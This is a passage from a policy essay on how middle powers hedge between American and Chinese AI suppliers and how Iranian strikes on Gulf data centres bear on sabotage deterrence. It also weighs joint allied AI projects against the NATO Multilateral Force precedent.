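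Another measure is how much text the models process. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to many companies' models. In the week of 3–9 August, Chinese models on OpenRouter processed 34.25 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and American models 9.17 trillion, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI models sweep top spots in major rankings* (2026). The ratio was almost four to one, down from more than six to one a week earlier, so a single week is a poor guide. These figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

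### What countries have chosen

Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that Washington required G42 in the Emirates and HUMAIN in Saudi Arabia to phase out Huawei hardware and divest from Chinese technology platforms to get American chips. Both companies got their chip approvals in November 2025, and Microsoft has committed $15.2 billion to the Emirates.

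Huawei had much less to offer the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In July 2025 it was trying to sell older Ascend 910B chips to both countries and to Thailand, in quantities in the low thousands, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). The two Gulf states had recently agreed deals for well over a million Nvidia and AMD chips. Digital Watch's *Huawei challenges Nvidia in global AI chip market* adds that Huawei had not completed any sales. A training run of 10^26 operations would take more than two and a half years on 3,000 Nvidia H100s, which are more powerful than Huawei's chips. So G42 gave up little computing power by dropping Huawei, though it did lose a bargaining position.

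Singapore hedges between American and Chinese models through SEA-LION, which adapts both Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen to Southeast Asian languages. Ward-Jackson and McBride consider the team skilled at this work, though well short of the frontier. If Meta or Alibaba stopped releasing models, the team could keep its datasets and tests and apply them to whichever good model was still available.

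India has not turned to China for chips or models. It depends on American chips but is considering domestic models for its most sensitive departments.

Malaysia is more open to both suppliers. By September 2026 Huawei was exploring the Malaysian and Egyptian markets, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, 2026). Two months later the US required licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia. Thailand and Brazil are on the same US list, and Huawei had approached buyers in Thailand and was considering Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). The US said it was acting because chips might be diverted, so the overlap with Huawei's target markets may be a coincidence, but a government on the list could still take it as a warning.

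### Whether China could replace American suppliers

China is already a real alternative for AI models, since anyone can download Kimi K3 or Qwen, but it is a poor one for chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will therefore provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and less than the Emirates could import in a year under their 2025 agreement if all the imported chips were Blackwells.

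Huawei's tightest constraint is high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside an AI processor that feeds it data. Chinese factories will supply enough in 2026 for only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips. Most of the rest use slower memory or a stockpile of foreign parts that Epoch AI expects to run out this year. American export controls stop South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung from selling their latest memory to China. South Korea's compliance therefore limits what China can sell to other countries that want to hedge.

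If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. That would be an enormous increase, but a single frontier training cluster may need the equivalent of nearly 11 million H100s by then.

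The largest data centres show a similar gap. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The estimate combines the site's power capacity, inferred from satellite images of cooling equipment, with a judgement about which chips it holds. By Cottier and Bye's calculation, Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest American site. Epoch AI's other figure for Colossus 2 would make it about 5 percent. At the usual 40 percent efficiency, Horinger would need almost a year for a training run of 10^27 operations. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese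 sites may be slightly larger than Horinger.

Huawei is not trying to export many chips at present. Shilov (2026) reported the change of plan on 21 September in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*. Later that month Eric Xu, one of the company's leaders, said Huawei lacked the capacity to meet Chinese demand and was supplying only a limited number of customers abroad, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Huawei had also raised the price of one Ascend chip by 60 percent.

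On 30 November, Huawei began offering overseas customers a cloud service that runs on its Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). The service is convenient for a company that needs computing power for a month, but Huawei or Beijing could cut off a government's access at any time.

In a document that The Wire China reviewed, Nvidia made a much larger claim for its rival, telling the US government that Huawei had the flexibility to "satisfy global AI chip demand". Epoch AI's production estimates are more convincing, because Nvidia wanted permission to sell its own chips in China, gave no timeframe and ignored the difference in performance.

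American policy could still make China a bigger supplier. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself before 2028 or 2029, and could let it build competing data centres abroad. A country renting from such a data centre would depend on Beijing for access and on Washington for the next generation of chips.

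### What a second supplier does to a threat

The case for hedging is that a threat to cut off supplies loses force if the target can get much the same thing elsewhere. If Washington withdrew Claude from an Indonesian ministry that already had Qwen running on its own computers, the ministry would still have a model, though a worse one. Washington would lose a customer and might achieve nothing. Each superpower also has a reason to offer better terms if it knows the country can turn to the other.

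Hedging has a less obvious effect on whether a country builds its own model. The earlier model of a sabotage threat assumed that a country whose project failed had nothing left. Suppose instead that it could fall back on Chinese technology worth H. It then builds if:

(1 − p) × V + p × H − C > q × A + (1 − q) × H

The other letters keep their earlier meanings and values (V = 100, C = 30, A = 40). If H is 25, the chance of sabotage needed to deter the country changes as follows.

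| Chance that Washington keeps its promise | Without a Chinese supplier | With a Chinese supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 30% | 40% |
| Even | 50% | 50% |
| None | 70% | 60% |

Chinese open models could weaken American threats against countries that trust Washington, because those countries would risk less by building their own models. In countries that distrust Washington, Chinese models could provide a fallback that reduces demand for a national frontier model, making those countries easier to deter.

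The formula assumes that the country can get the chips it needs. If Washington stopped deliveries, Huawei could not supply enough replacements for a frontier training run. A second supplier also would not protect the data centre from attack.

### How a hedge can fail

Switching takes time, particularly for chips. Programs written for Nvidia's software have to be rewritten for Huawei's, which is less mature. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI also describes the software for Chinese chips in general as unstable and poorly documented. Huawei counts 5,270 developers using its AI chip software each month, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

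Huawei's chip-design arm says that developers depend much less on Nvidia's software than they did two years ago, and DeepSeek has released tools that make Huawei's Ascend chips easier to use. Chinese laboratories still train their models mostly on Nvidia chips, but they rely more on domestic chips to run the finished models. A middle power that switched to Chinese chips would probably do the same, so those chips are a better backup for running existing models, such as those in a hospital's software, than for training new ones.

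Models are easier to replace, but a government still has to test the new one and connect it to existing systems. The American cut-off of June 2026 lasted nineteen days. A ministry that needed three months to switch because it had never practised would have regained access before its substitute was ready.

China can impose conditions too. The Chinese government could restrict access to the country's cloud services or tell companies to stop publishing their best models, and a country that had left American suppliers would then have little to bargain with. A downloaded model is safer from such restrictions, although a defence ministry may worry that it contains hidden flaws.

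A country can also lose access merely because a supplier suspects it of hedging. Chatham House warns that buying from American, Chinese and European suppliers may make all three suspicious, especially in defence. A hedge is most useful if it is ready before a crisis, which is also when it is most likely to offend suppliers. Keeping a tested copy of Qwen on a government server should cause less trouble than installing Huawei chips beside Nvidia's, and at present it would also replace more of what the country would lose in an American cut-off.

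Even a good hedge may fail if many countries need it at once. Ten countries can download Qwen at the same time without limiting each other's access, but if each wanted chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, together they would need more than Huawei's entire output for 2026.

### Choosing together or choosing one side

Brookings argues that middle powers can keep a real choice between the two suppliers if they act together. Chatham House's suggestions for doing this include joint purchases and common procurement standards. For example, if ten governments required AI applications to work with several companies' models, developers would have a stronger reason to comply than if Singapore alone required it. Such a group could also share the cost of testing substitutes. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, Liu (2026) similarly favours partnerships that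 draw on members' different strengths over each country pursuing independence.

However, collective buying does not increase the supply of Chinese chips, so it can preserve a choice of models and applications much sooner than a choice of hardware. Governments may also disagree about China, since a coalition that includes India and Malaysia would have trouble agreeing on which Chinese products are safe.

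Hass (2025), writing about Southeast Asia, thinks balancing between the two superpowers is uncomfortable but better than appearing to side with one against the other, which he considers dangerous and limiting. His advice fits countries that trade heavily with both and rely on neither for their survival. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) predicts that many states will keep hedging, as they have for decades, despite American pressure to choose.

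The case for committing to one side is strongest for a country that already depends on that side for its defence. Alignment is simpler to manage and can bring earlier access to better technology. Chatham House cites the Emirates as having aligned from a position of strength, using its money and energy to obtain data centres and advanced models. It describes alignment as a bet that the chosen superpower will remain willing and able to provide access, and recommends that countries put the terms in writing and keep enough expertise at home to be able to end the arrangement.

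For South Korea or Israel, adding Huawei chips would risk American protection for very little computing power. Either country could align with the United States on chips and still keep several downloaded models in reserve, including Chinese ones for civilian work. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia have less freedom to do this, because Washington has already asked their main AI companies to cut ties with China and could extend the demand to models.

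## Regional rivals and attacks on data centres

A country that chooses one superpower's technology can obtain new chips but also make enemies. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit American-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates, whose main AI company had dropped its Chinese suppliers to satisfy Washington. Hendrycks and colleagues designed MAIM around threats between the United States and China, and nothing in it would have stopped Iran.

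### Why a great-power standoff may not restrain partners

Even if MAIM deterred the United States and China from attacking each other's data centres, neither could guarantee the same restraint from Iran, Pakistan or North Korea. Smaller countries might even find it safer to attack each other, since both superpowers would want to keep the fighting limited.

This resembles the stability-instability paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder set out in 1965. If two nuclear rivals are confident that neither will start an all-out war, each can start a limited one at less risk. The usual example is the Kargil war of 1999 between India and Pakistan, which both already had nuclear weapons. Pakistani soldiers posing as militants crossed the line that divides Kashmir. India fought them for about two months with artillery and aircraft, but kept its forces on its own side of the line.

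S. Paul Kapur, who studies South Asian security, reads Kargil differently. He argues that Pakistan was relying on the danger of nuclear war to discourage India from hitting back hard and to bring in other governments. Snyder's paradox also concerns a single pair of rivals. Extending it to their partners assumes that a superpower would rather tolerate an attack on a partner than risk a larger war. Whether it would depends on how much the partner matters to it.

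In a catalytic war, a smaller state deliberately draws a larger one into its own conflict. The clearest nuclear example is a plan that South Africa made in the late 1970s and never carried out. The government would keep its bombs secret at first. If Soviet-backed forces seriously threatened the country, it would tell Western governments about the bombs in private, and if they still did not help, it would announce or test one. The government hoped that the United States would step in rather than let a nuclear crisis develop.

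AI sabotage could make catalytic war easier because it is hard to trace, so a victim may retaliate against the wrong country. If only the United States and China could sabotage a frontier data centre, Washington would be fairly sure whom to blame. If ten countries could, one of them might attack an American project and leave Beijing to face the response.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

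The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Before sunrise the next morning, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, gives this account and describes the strikes as the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) reports that they disrupted banking, payment and ride-hailing services across the Gulf for more than 24 hours.

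Repairing the buildings took much longer than restoring the services. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), AWS reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting. AWS divides each region into at least three "availability zones", within 100 kilometres of each other but far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. In April the Bahrain region lost a second zone and went completely offline.

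On 15 September AWS gave up on recovering data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Markovic (2026) reports in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that AWS was still working on the other two Emirati zones and would give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. By then the Bahrain region will probably have been offline for most of a year.

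By September most customers had moved to other AWS regions, using backups or data they could still reach, as Haranas (2026) describes in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. They could do this because Amazon has data centres on several continents. A middle power training a model at its only large site would have no other large site to move the training to.

Delaney's forecast about Chinese sabotage treats a six-month delay as serious, and these attacks caused a longer one. But AWS may have chosen part of the delay, since it makes little sense to install expensive equipment in a country still under attack. On 17 November Iran fired drones at an American military radar in Bahrain, according to *Iran attacks US military radar system in Bahrain with drones* (Abdallah and Choukeir, 2026).

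Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from the regular army, claimed several more attacks.

| Date in 2026 | What Iran did or claimed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two Amazon sites in the Emirates and damaged one in Bahrain | Amazon confirmed damage to all three |
| 2 April | The IRGC claimed strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | Nobody verified the claims at the time, but Amazon lost its second Bahrain zone that month |
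| 3 April | An IRGC general threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi | Construction was continuing in September |
| 21 July | The IRGC claimed a cruise-missile attack on Amazon in Bahrain | Satellite images show extensive damage, though some may be from earlier attacks |

bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026) reports the April claims, and CNBC said it could not verify the IRGC's account of the July attack. The IRGC said in both months that it had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, so at least one claim was exaggerated unless the two referred to different buildings. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a CNN article, reports that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres by August. One was in Iran, and the United States hit it in response to the Iranian attacks.

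### Did Iran choose them deliberately?

RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran aimed at the Emirati data centres. Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise, and a Shahed can easily hit such a large building. Soon afterwards Tasnim, an Iranian news agency, listed American technology companies' offices and infrastructure as legitimate targets. Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that another agency, Fars, said Iran had attacked the Bahrain site to identify its role in supporting enemy military and intelligence work.

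The evidence about Bahrain in March is weaker. AWS said a drone had come down near its building, so Iran either missed or was aiming at something else and took credit later. Early reports blamed falling debris for a fire at a site in the UAE, although AWS said drones had directly struck two sites in the country. The list of targets appeared after the first strikes and could have been invented to justify them. By July, however, the IRGC was announcing attacks on Amazon by name, which makes it hard to doubt that those attacks were deliberate.

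Iran's stated reasons for the attacks varied. In April it said it was responding to the killing of Iranians. In July it cited American strikes on the construction site of the Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to *IRGC Attacks Amazon Data Center in Bahrain in Response to US Strikes* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. CNN's article gives a different reason for the July attack, that Amazon provides cloud services for American military intelligence. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and hurt American technology companies, whose shares matter to the US stock market.

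The American armed forces use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work. Responsible Statecraft argues that the cloud serving Gulf banks was also processing targeting data for the war. But AWS's cloud is spread over buildings in many countries, so neither point shows that the damaged buildings did any military work. RUSI thinks Iran almost certainly did not know whether they did.

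Iran attacked the data centres during a war because they belonged to an American company and might serve Iran's enemies. It did not cite the training of a dangerous model in the Gulf as a reason. The attacks therefore provide little evidence about whether a threat of sabotage could persuade a country to stop a frontier project. They do show that a regional power can disable a data centre for more than six months, and that American ownership does not protect it. The presence of American companies at the Abu Dhabi campus gives Washington a reason not to attack it but makes it a more attractive target for Tehran.

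### Threatening Washington through Abu Dhabi

The threat of 3 April was closer to deterrence than the March strikes had been. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari published a video with satellite images of the Stargate campus. He said Iran would attack the campus if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power stations and desalination plants. A ceasefire followed within days, so it is impossible to tell whether the threat influenced Washington.

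The ceasefire broke down in July. On 30 November, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reported a broader threat from Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council. Rezaei said that if the United States ordered new strikes, Iran could attack American-linked data centres across the region and cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century". That is a great exaggeration for the sites operating now, but it would be less of one if American companies moved a large part of their computing to the Gulf.

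Both threats are meant to restrain Washington, but Iran would carry them out by destroying buildings on Emirati soil. The Emirati government cannot promise that the United States will hold back, and it would still be a target even if it ended its AI programme, because it hosts American troops. A threat should come with an assurance that the target will be spared if it complies, but that assurance is useless to a country that does not control the behaviour Iran wants to change.

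The Emirates could ask American companies to leave, but they would lose the chips and expertise that make the campus valuable. G42 was one of only two non-American companies on an IRGC list of 18 targets. Responsible Statecraft attributes this to G42's decision to side with the United States. Buying from both superpowers might have made G42 less conspicuous, but the American bases would have remained.

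### The Emirates' new plan

The Emirates originally planned to build the five-gigawatt project on a single campus of 26 square kilometres. In September, six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the government was revising this plan, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four of them said the campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country.

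The first phase, a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, is expected to stay where it is, with some added protection. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. For the rest, officials are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete, and spare power and cooling systems. They may put the most sensitive facilities, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The redesign also includes drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming.

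Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the cost and schedule. G42 said work was going ahead as planned and that it kept the details under review. Earlier that month, the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that construction in Abu Dhabi had continued through the war, and that HUMAIN was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for Saudi data centres.

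Customers may be harder to keep than builders. The Wall Street Journal's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the campus's intended first tenant, had not yet signed a lease. OpenAI told Reuters that it was making good progress. CNN's article adds that data-centre insurance has become much more expensive and that some insurers will not cover certain risks. So an attack can slow an AI programme by making its partners nervous, even if it destroys nothing the programme needs.

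### Can data centres be protected?

MAIM assumes that large data centres are easy targets, and many people in the industry agree. Philip Wray, an insurance executive quoted by CNN, compares them to giant warehouses and thinks that little can be done to harden them against bombs and drones. They usually rely on fences, guards and cameras, which are meant to keep people out.

The equipment outside a data centre is especially exposed. Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat, so a one-gigawatt site has to release about a gigawatt of heat into the air or water. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment has pointed out that an attacker can shut a site down by destroying enough of its cooling equipment. Putting the chips inside a mountain would protect the most expensive part, but the coolers would still need a way to get the heat out. The owner could replace destroyed coolers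 sooner than a hall full of chips, though.

Air defences help, though a large attack can overwhelm them. Suppose that Iran sends twenty drones at one site and the defences have an independent 95 percent chance of stopping each. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent

If the defences stop 99 percent, it falls to 18 percent. Hardening a building with concrete makes imperfect air defences more useful, because a single drone that gets through might only damage a wall, whereas it could start a serious fire in an ordinary building.

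Spreading the project across several sites limits how much a single attack can destroy. If a country puts the whole project on one campus that has a 10 percent chance of being destroyed in a year, it has the same chance of losing everything. If it builds ten equal sites with the same risk each, it has a 65 percent chance of losing at least one, but only about a one in 7,000 chance of losing more than half.

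This calculation assumes that losses are independent, which is not true in a war. AWS had already spread its Bahrain region over several zones, which works well against floods and power cuts. But Iran could choose its targets, and the damage exceeded what AWS had designed the region to withstand. Ten lightly defended sites might just give Iran ten easy targets, so the Emirati plan depends on strengthening the sites' defences as well as spreading them out.

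Dispersal also suits running AI models better than training them. If one site fails, another can answer a hospital's requests. A training run is harder to divide because its chips constantly exchange data. Losing one site could stop the whole run, although developers could restart it on the remaining chips from the latest saved copy of the model. Distance is not a great obstacle in a country as small as the Emirates. A signal could travel from Abu Dhabi to the mountains of Fujairah in about a millisecond, but the links between sites would have to carry an enormous amount of data.

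Data centres can therefore be protected to some extent. A government spending $30 billion on one cluster can probably afford defences that make drone attacks much less damaging. The same defences would give much less protection against the United States or China, which have heavier bombs, more missiles and better cyberattacks. Hardening a data centre by building it inside a mountain could also worry a great power that already distrusted the project, because satellite images would not show how many chips were inside. Iran put its Fordow enrichment plant under a mountain, which gave outsiders another reason to suspect it was for weapons.

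### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan have more reason to fear particular military uses of each other's AI than a frontier model as such. Pakistan keeps some of its nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, so it would have a serious problem if Indian software became much better at finding them in satellite images. But bombing a data centre in Mumbai would not solve this, because India could run a trained system on a small cluster elsewhere. India's subsidised computing is also spread across many providers, so Pakistan would have no single important site to attack.

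When India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, the targets they announced included militant camps, air bases and air defences. This is weak evidence about whether they would attack AI data centres, because neither yet had a large frontier cluster worth attacking. But the conflict shows that they can exchange missiles and drones without escalating to all-out war, so a future data centre could be at risk in a limited conflict.

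India and Pakistan have a useful precedent for protecting data centres. In 1988 they promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, even after the Kargil war. A similar list of large data centres would reveal little, because such buildings are hard to hide. Agreeing on what to include would be harder, since a data centre that serves banks may also serve the army. RUSI notes that an attacker can legally target such a site under certain conditions, including that the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians.

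### The two Koreas

North Korea has the clearest reason of any regional rival to fear a neighbour's AI, but the Modern War Institute's scenario, in which South Korean AI tracks the North's forces, is hypothetical. If South Korea had such a system, Pyongyang would probably build more missiles and hide them better before it risked war with the United States by bombing a data centre.

A limited attack is still possible. In 2010 North Korea shelled Yeonpyeong Island and killed four people, and the South fired back without starting a wider war. In 2013 a cyberattack wiped tens of thousands of computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, and Seoul blamed the North. A cyberattack on an AI cluster would fit this pattern better than a missile strike, and Pyongyang could deny it. But neither incident was an attempt to stop the South from developing a technology, so although they show what North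 Korea might be able to do, they aren't evidence of how it views South Korean AI.

South Korea has little to gain from looking for a North Korean frontier cluster. The North is far more likely to download a capable open model, such as Kimi K3, and use it for hacking than to build such a cluster. Seoul could not remove that ability by destroying one data centre, so it would do better to fix the security flaws in its own software.

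### Israel and its neighbours

Attacks on data centres by regional rivals are the strongest evidence that governments treat a rival's AI as a military threat. On 31 March the IRGC accused the 18 companies on its list of providing targeting data for assassinations of Iranians. Small Wars Journal reports that a list of 29 technology sites included some in Israel as well as the Gulf. RUSI says Israel has used cloud-based AI in its war in Gaza, so the idea behind the accusation is not far-fetched, though Iran had other reasons to attack American companies.

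This is a fear of AI that an enemy is already using. To stop Israel from training a better model, an attacker would have to hit different targets, perhaps the cluster that Nebius operates in Israel, and this would not affect the systems Israel already has. Attacking Amazon's data centres in Bahrain would achieve even less.

Israel bombed reactors in Iraq and Syria before either country had a bomb, and it might likewise attack a rival's AI project early. But it has less reason to attack the region's largest AI projects, which are in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The Emirates and Israel have had diplomatic relations since 2020, and Iran has attacked both. American companies also have a large stake in the Gulf projects, so an Israeli attack would damage the property of companies from Israel's main ally.

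Israel might see an Iranian cluster built with Chinese chips as it saw the Syrian reactor it bombed, especially if it expected Iran to use the models for cyberattacks. If Chinese engineers worked at the cluster, an Israeli strike could kill some of them, and China would have to decide whether to respond. A regional war could then weaken the restraint between the superpowers that MAIM is supposed to produce.

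## Joint allied projects as an alternative to national ones

A middle power that builds frontier AI by itself has to pay for the whole data centre and defend it. It could instead join a project with allies. The usual argument for joint projects is that a country with a share in a good model has less reason to build its own. In the 1960s, American officials hoped that a share in an allied nuclear force would similarly give West Germany less reason to build its own nuclear weapons.

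### How good a share has to be

The earlier formula for sabotage threats also gives a rough test of this argument. If nobody threatens the country, it builds its own model when:

V − C > q × S

Let V be the value of a national model, C its cost, S the value of a share in the joint project, and q the chance that the partners honour that share. The joint project keeps the country from building its own model if qS is at least V − C. With the earlier values (V = 100, C = 30), a share worth 90 is enough only if the country puts q at 78 percent or more, and a share worth 60 is never enough. If the national project would cost 85, a share worth 40 with a 50 percent chance of being honoured would be enough.

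Sharing a joint project works best as an alternative for countries that could barely afford to build their own model, such as Israel. South Korea, which could more easily afford its own, would want a much better offer. A country could also join the project and still build its own model, unless the agreement forbids this.

How far a country can trust its share in a joint project depends mostly on who controls the finished model. If a great power leads the project, it can withdraw its allies' access. Middle powers that build a model without a great power depend only on each other, but they have far less compute. An international body could replace national projects altogether, though the great powers would have to give up their own.

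### A nuclear fleet with mixed crews

The Multilateral Force was an American plan for a fleet of missile ships that NATO members would own and crew together. By 1960, the United States already kept thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe. Allied forces could use some of them, but only after the American president released them. West Germany therefore had some say over short-range weapons on its soil but none over the long-range missiles that protected it.

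According to Kustnetsov's *The Multilateral Force debates* (2004), Washington offered NATO five submarines with 80 Polaris missiles in December 1960 if the Europeans could agree on how to manage them. After the Nassau meeting two years later, President Kennedy's officials switched to surface ships. Press' *Details Of Nuclear Force Proposals* (1963) describes about 200 missiles on 26 or more surface vessels, probably redesigned cargo ships. The American negotiator, Livingston Merchant, put the cost at a little over $1.8 billion. Allied shipyards could build surface ships, which was one of their advantages.

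The command arrangements were as follows:

- Sailors from several countries would serve on each ship.
- NATO's supreme commander, who is always an American, would command the fleet.
- A committee of members would have to agree unanimously before anyone fired a missile, so every member had a veto.
- Members without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire their own. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson, wanted any treaty on a joint force to include this.

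The force's purpose was mainly political, since the United States would still own about 95 percent of NATO's nuclear weapons. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that in February 1963 Kennedy suspected the force would have no real attraction unless the United States gave up its veto, which he was unwilling to do. He also couldn't see why Europeans would trust each other more than they trusted Washington. His adviser Walt Rostow replied that the Germans did not trust the British, French or Italians and wanted to bind the United States to Germany. He added that a part in a nuclear force would symbolise "first-class citizenship" for them.

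Italy's demand was weaker. *The Special Committee* (Hughes, 1966), a study by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, concluded that the Italians mainly wanted a seat in any important NATO body.

### Why the force failed

Mixed crews turned out to be practical. From 1964 to late 1965, the American warship USS *Biddle* sailed with a crew that was half American and half from six allies, and Kustnetsov reports that the sailors worked together well.

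The allied governments were much harder to bring together. The Wilson Center's *Present at the Undoing*, based on Dutch cabinet records, shows that the Dutch foreign ministry listed six advantages of the force, all political. The defence minister called the force "inefficient, superfluous, and therefore undesirable". Greece and Turkey would take part only if the United States helped them pay. Britain thought the force was a costly answer to a German threat that did not exist, and feared that a limited role would make the Germans want a larger one.

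In late 1964 Britain proposed an Atlantic Nuclear Force instead, consisting mostly of British bombers and British and American submarines, with a smaller mixed-crew fleet. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reports that Johnson thought this unworkable because anything that satisfied West Germany would be unacceptable to Britain, and vice versa.

France had tolerated German interest in the Multilateral Force (MLF) until an agreement seemed close in October 1964. It then threatened to leave NATO and disrupt the Common Market if West Germany joined. The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Washington that Moscow would regard the force as a "hostile act". The Soviet ambassador predicted that the Germans would first replace unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto. This fear had some basis. The Crimson's *Germany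 and MLF* reported that the West German defence minister was openly talking of persuading Washington to give up its special position.

In December 1964, Johnson stopped pushing allies to join the proposed NATO nuclear force. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 322* (1964) told American officials not to press for a binding agreement, and Johnson leaked it to make sure they obeyed. The memorandum required American consent before any of the force's weapons could be fired, but allowed for a review of that requirement if Europe ever formed a political union able to decide on their use.

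The allies approved neither plan in 1965, but *Killing the MLF?* argues that the idea survived well into 1966 and that Britain deserves some credit for ending it. The U.S. State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 345* supports the later date, because in April 1966 Johnson was still asking for two sets of proposals on nuclear planning, one with a joint force and one without.

### The Nuclear Planning Group

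Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, had proposed a cheaper alternative in May 1965, in which four or five defense ministers would study how allies could take part in planning the use of nuclear weapons, including American long-range forces. NATO made this arrangement permanent in December 1966 as the Nuclear Planning Group.

Ministers from the United States, Britain, West Germany, Italy, Canada, the Netherlands and Turkey attended the first meeting of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, in Washington in April 1967. NATO (1967) reported that McNamara led a discussion of the alliance's strategic forces and missile defence. NATO's *50th Anniversary of the First Meeting of the NPG* explains that seats rotated at first and that the group worked as a kind of executive committee for a larger body open to all allies.

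NATO's non-nuclear members gained information and influence over nuclear plans, but no warheads and no vote on firing them. *NATO Nuclear Use Decision-Making During the Cold War* finds that the alliance deliberately kept its procedure for wartime nuclear decisions vague. The non-nuclear members wanted assurance that Washington would consult them, but giving them a veto would have made the nuclear threat less believable.

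### Did consultation do the work of ownership?

West Germany never built a bomb, and it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969. In September 1966 Hughes found that Bonn had been pressing less urgently for a "hardware solution", meaning shared weapons, since the spring of 1965. He thought a permanent planning group might well satisfy the remaining demand. It would be the only "inner circle" in NATO, so membership would also give the Germans some of the status they wanted.

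The timing is consistent with McNamara's proposal being a cause, but Hughes gave other causes too. War in Europe seemed less likely than it had a few years before, France would have reacted badly to shared weapons, and several allies feared that such weapons would ruin the chance of a treaty with Moscow. He also thought West Germany was unlikely to build its own bomb in any foreseeable circumstances. Consultation may therefore have satisfied a demand that was already shrinking.

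American officials had disagreed about what it would take to stop an eventual German bomb. Some members of the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought a joint force might be essential. Others thought consultation would be enough, especially if Washington made clear that its troops would not stay in a nuclear-armed Germany. McNamara resisted the idea that consultation was enough, according to a record published by the National Security Archive. When Denis Healey, then Britain's defence secretary, told him that the main benefit of sharing was educational and did not depend on ships, McNamara answered that the problem was far bigger and that there was a German public to consider.

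Historians of the alliance disagree about how much the threat to withdraw troops mattered. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* argues that guarantees alone did not restrain West Germany, and that Washington also had to threaten to abandon it. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka thinks coercion mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence works better.

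The fleet never sailed, so nobody tested shared ownership. I would read this record differently if it had sailed. Consultation was enough for a country that also had American troops on its soil, American pressure on its government and the prospect of a treaty.

A seat on a committee that discusses American AI models would probably do less for an ally than a similar seat did for West Germany on nuclear weapons. West Germany wanted a voice in a decision that nobody ever had to make. Governments want to use AI models every day, and a committee seat would not keep a hospital's software running.

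### Proposals for a shared AI project

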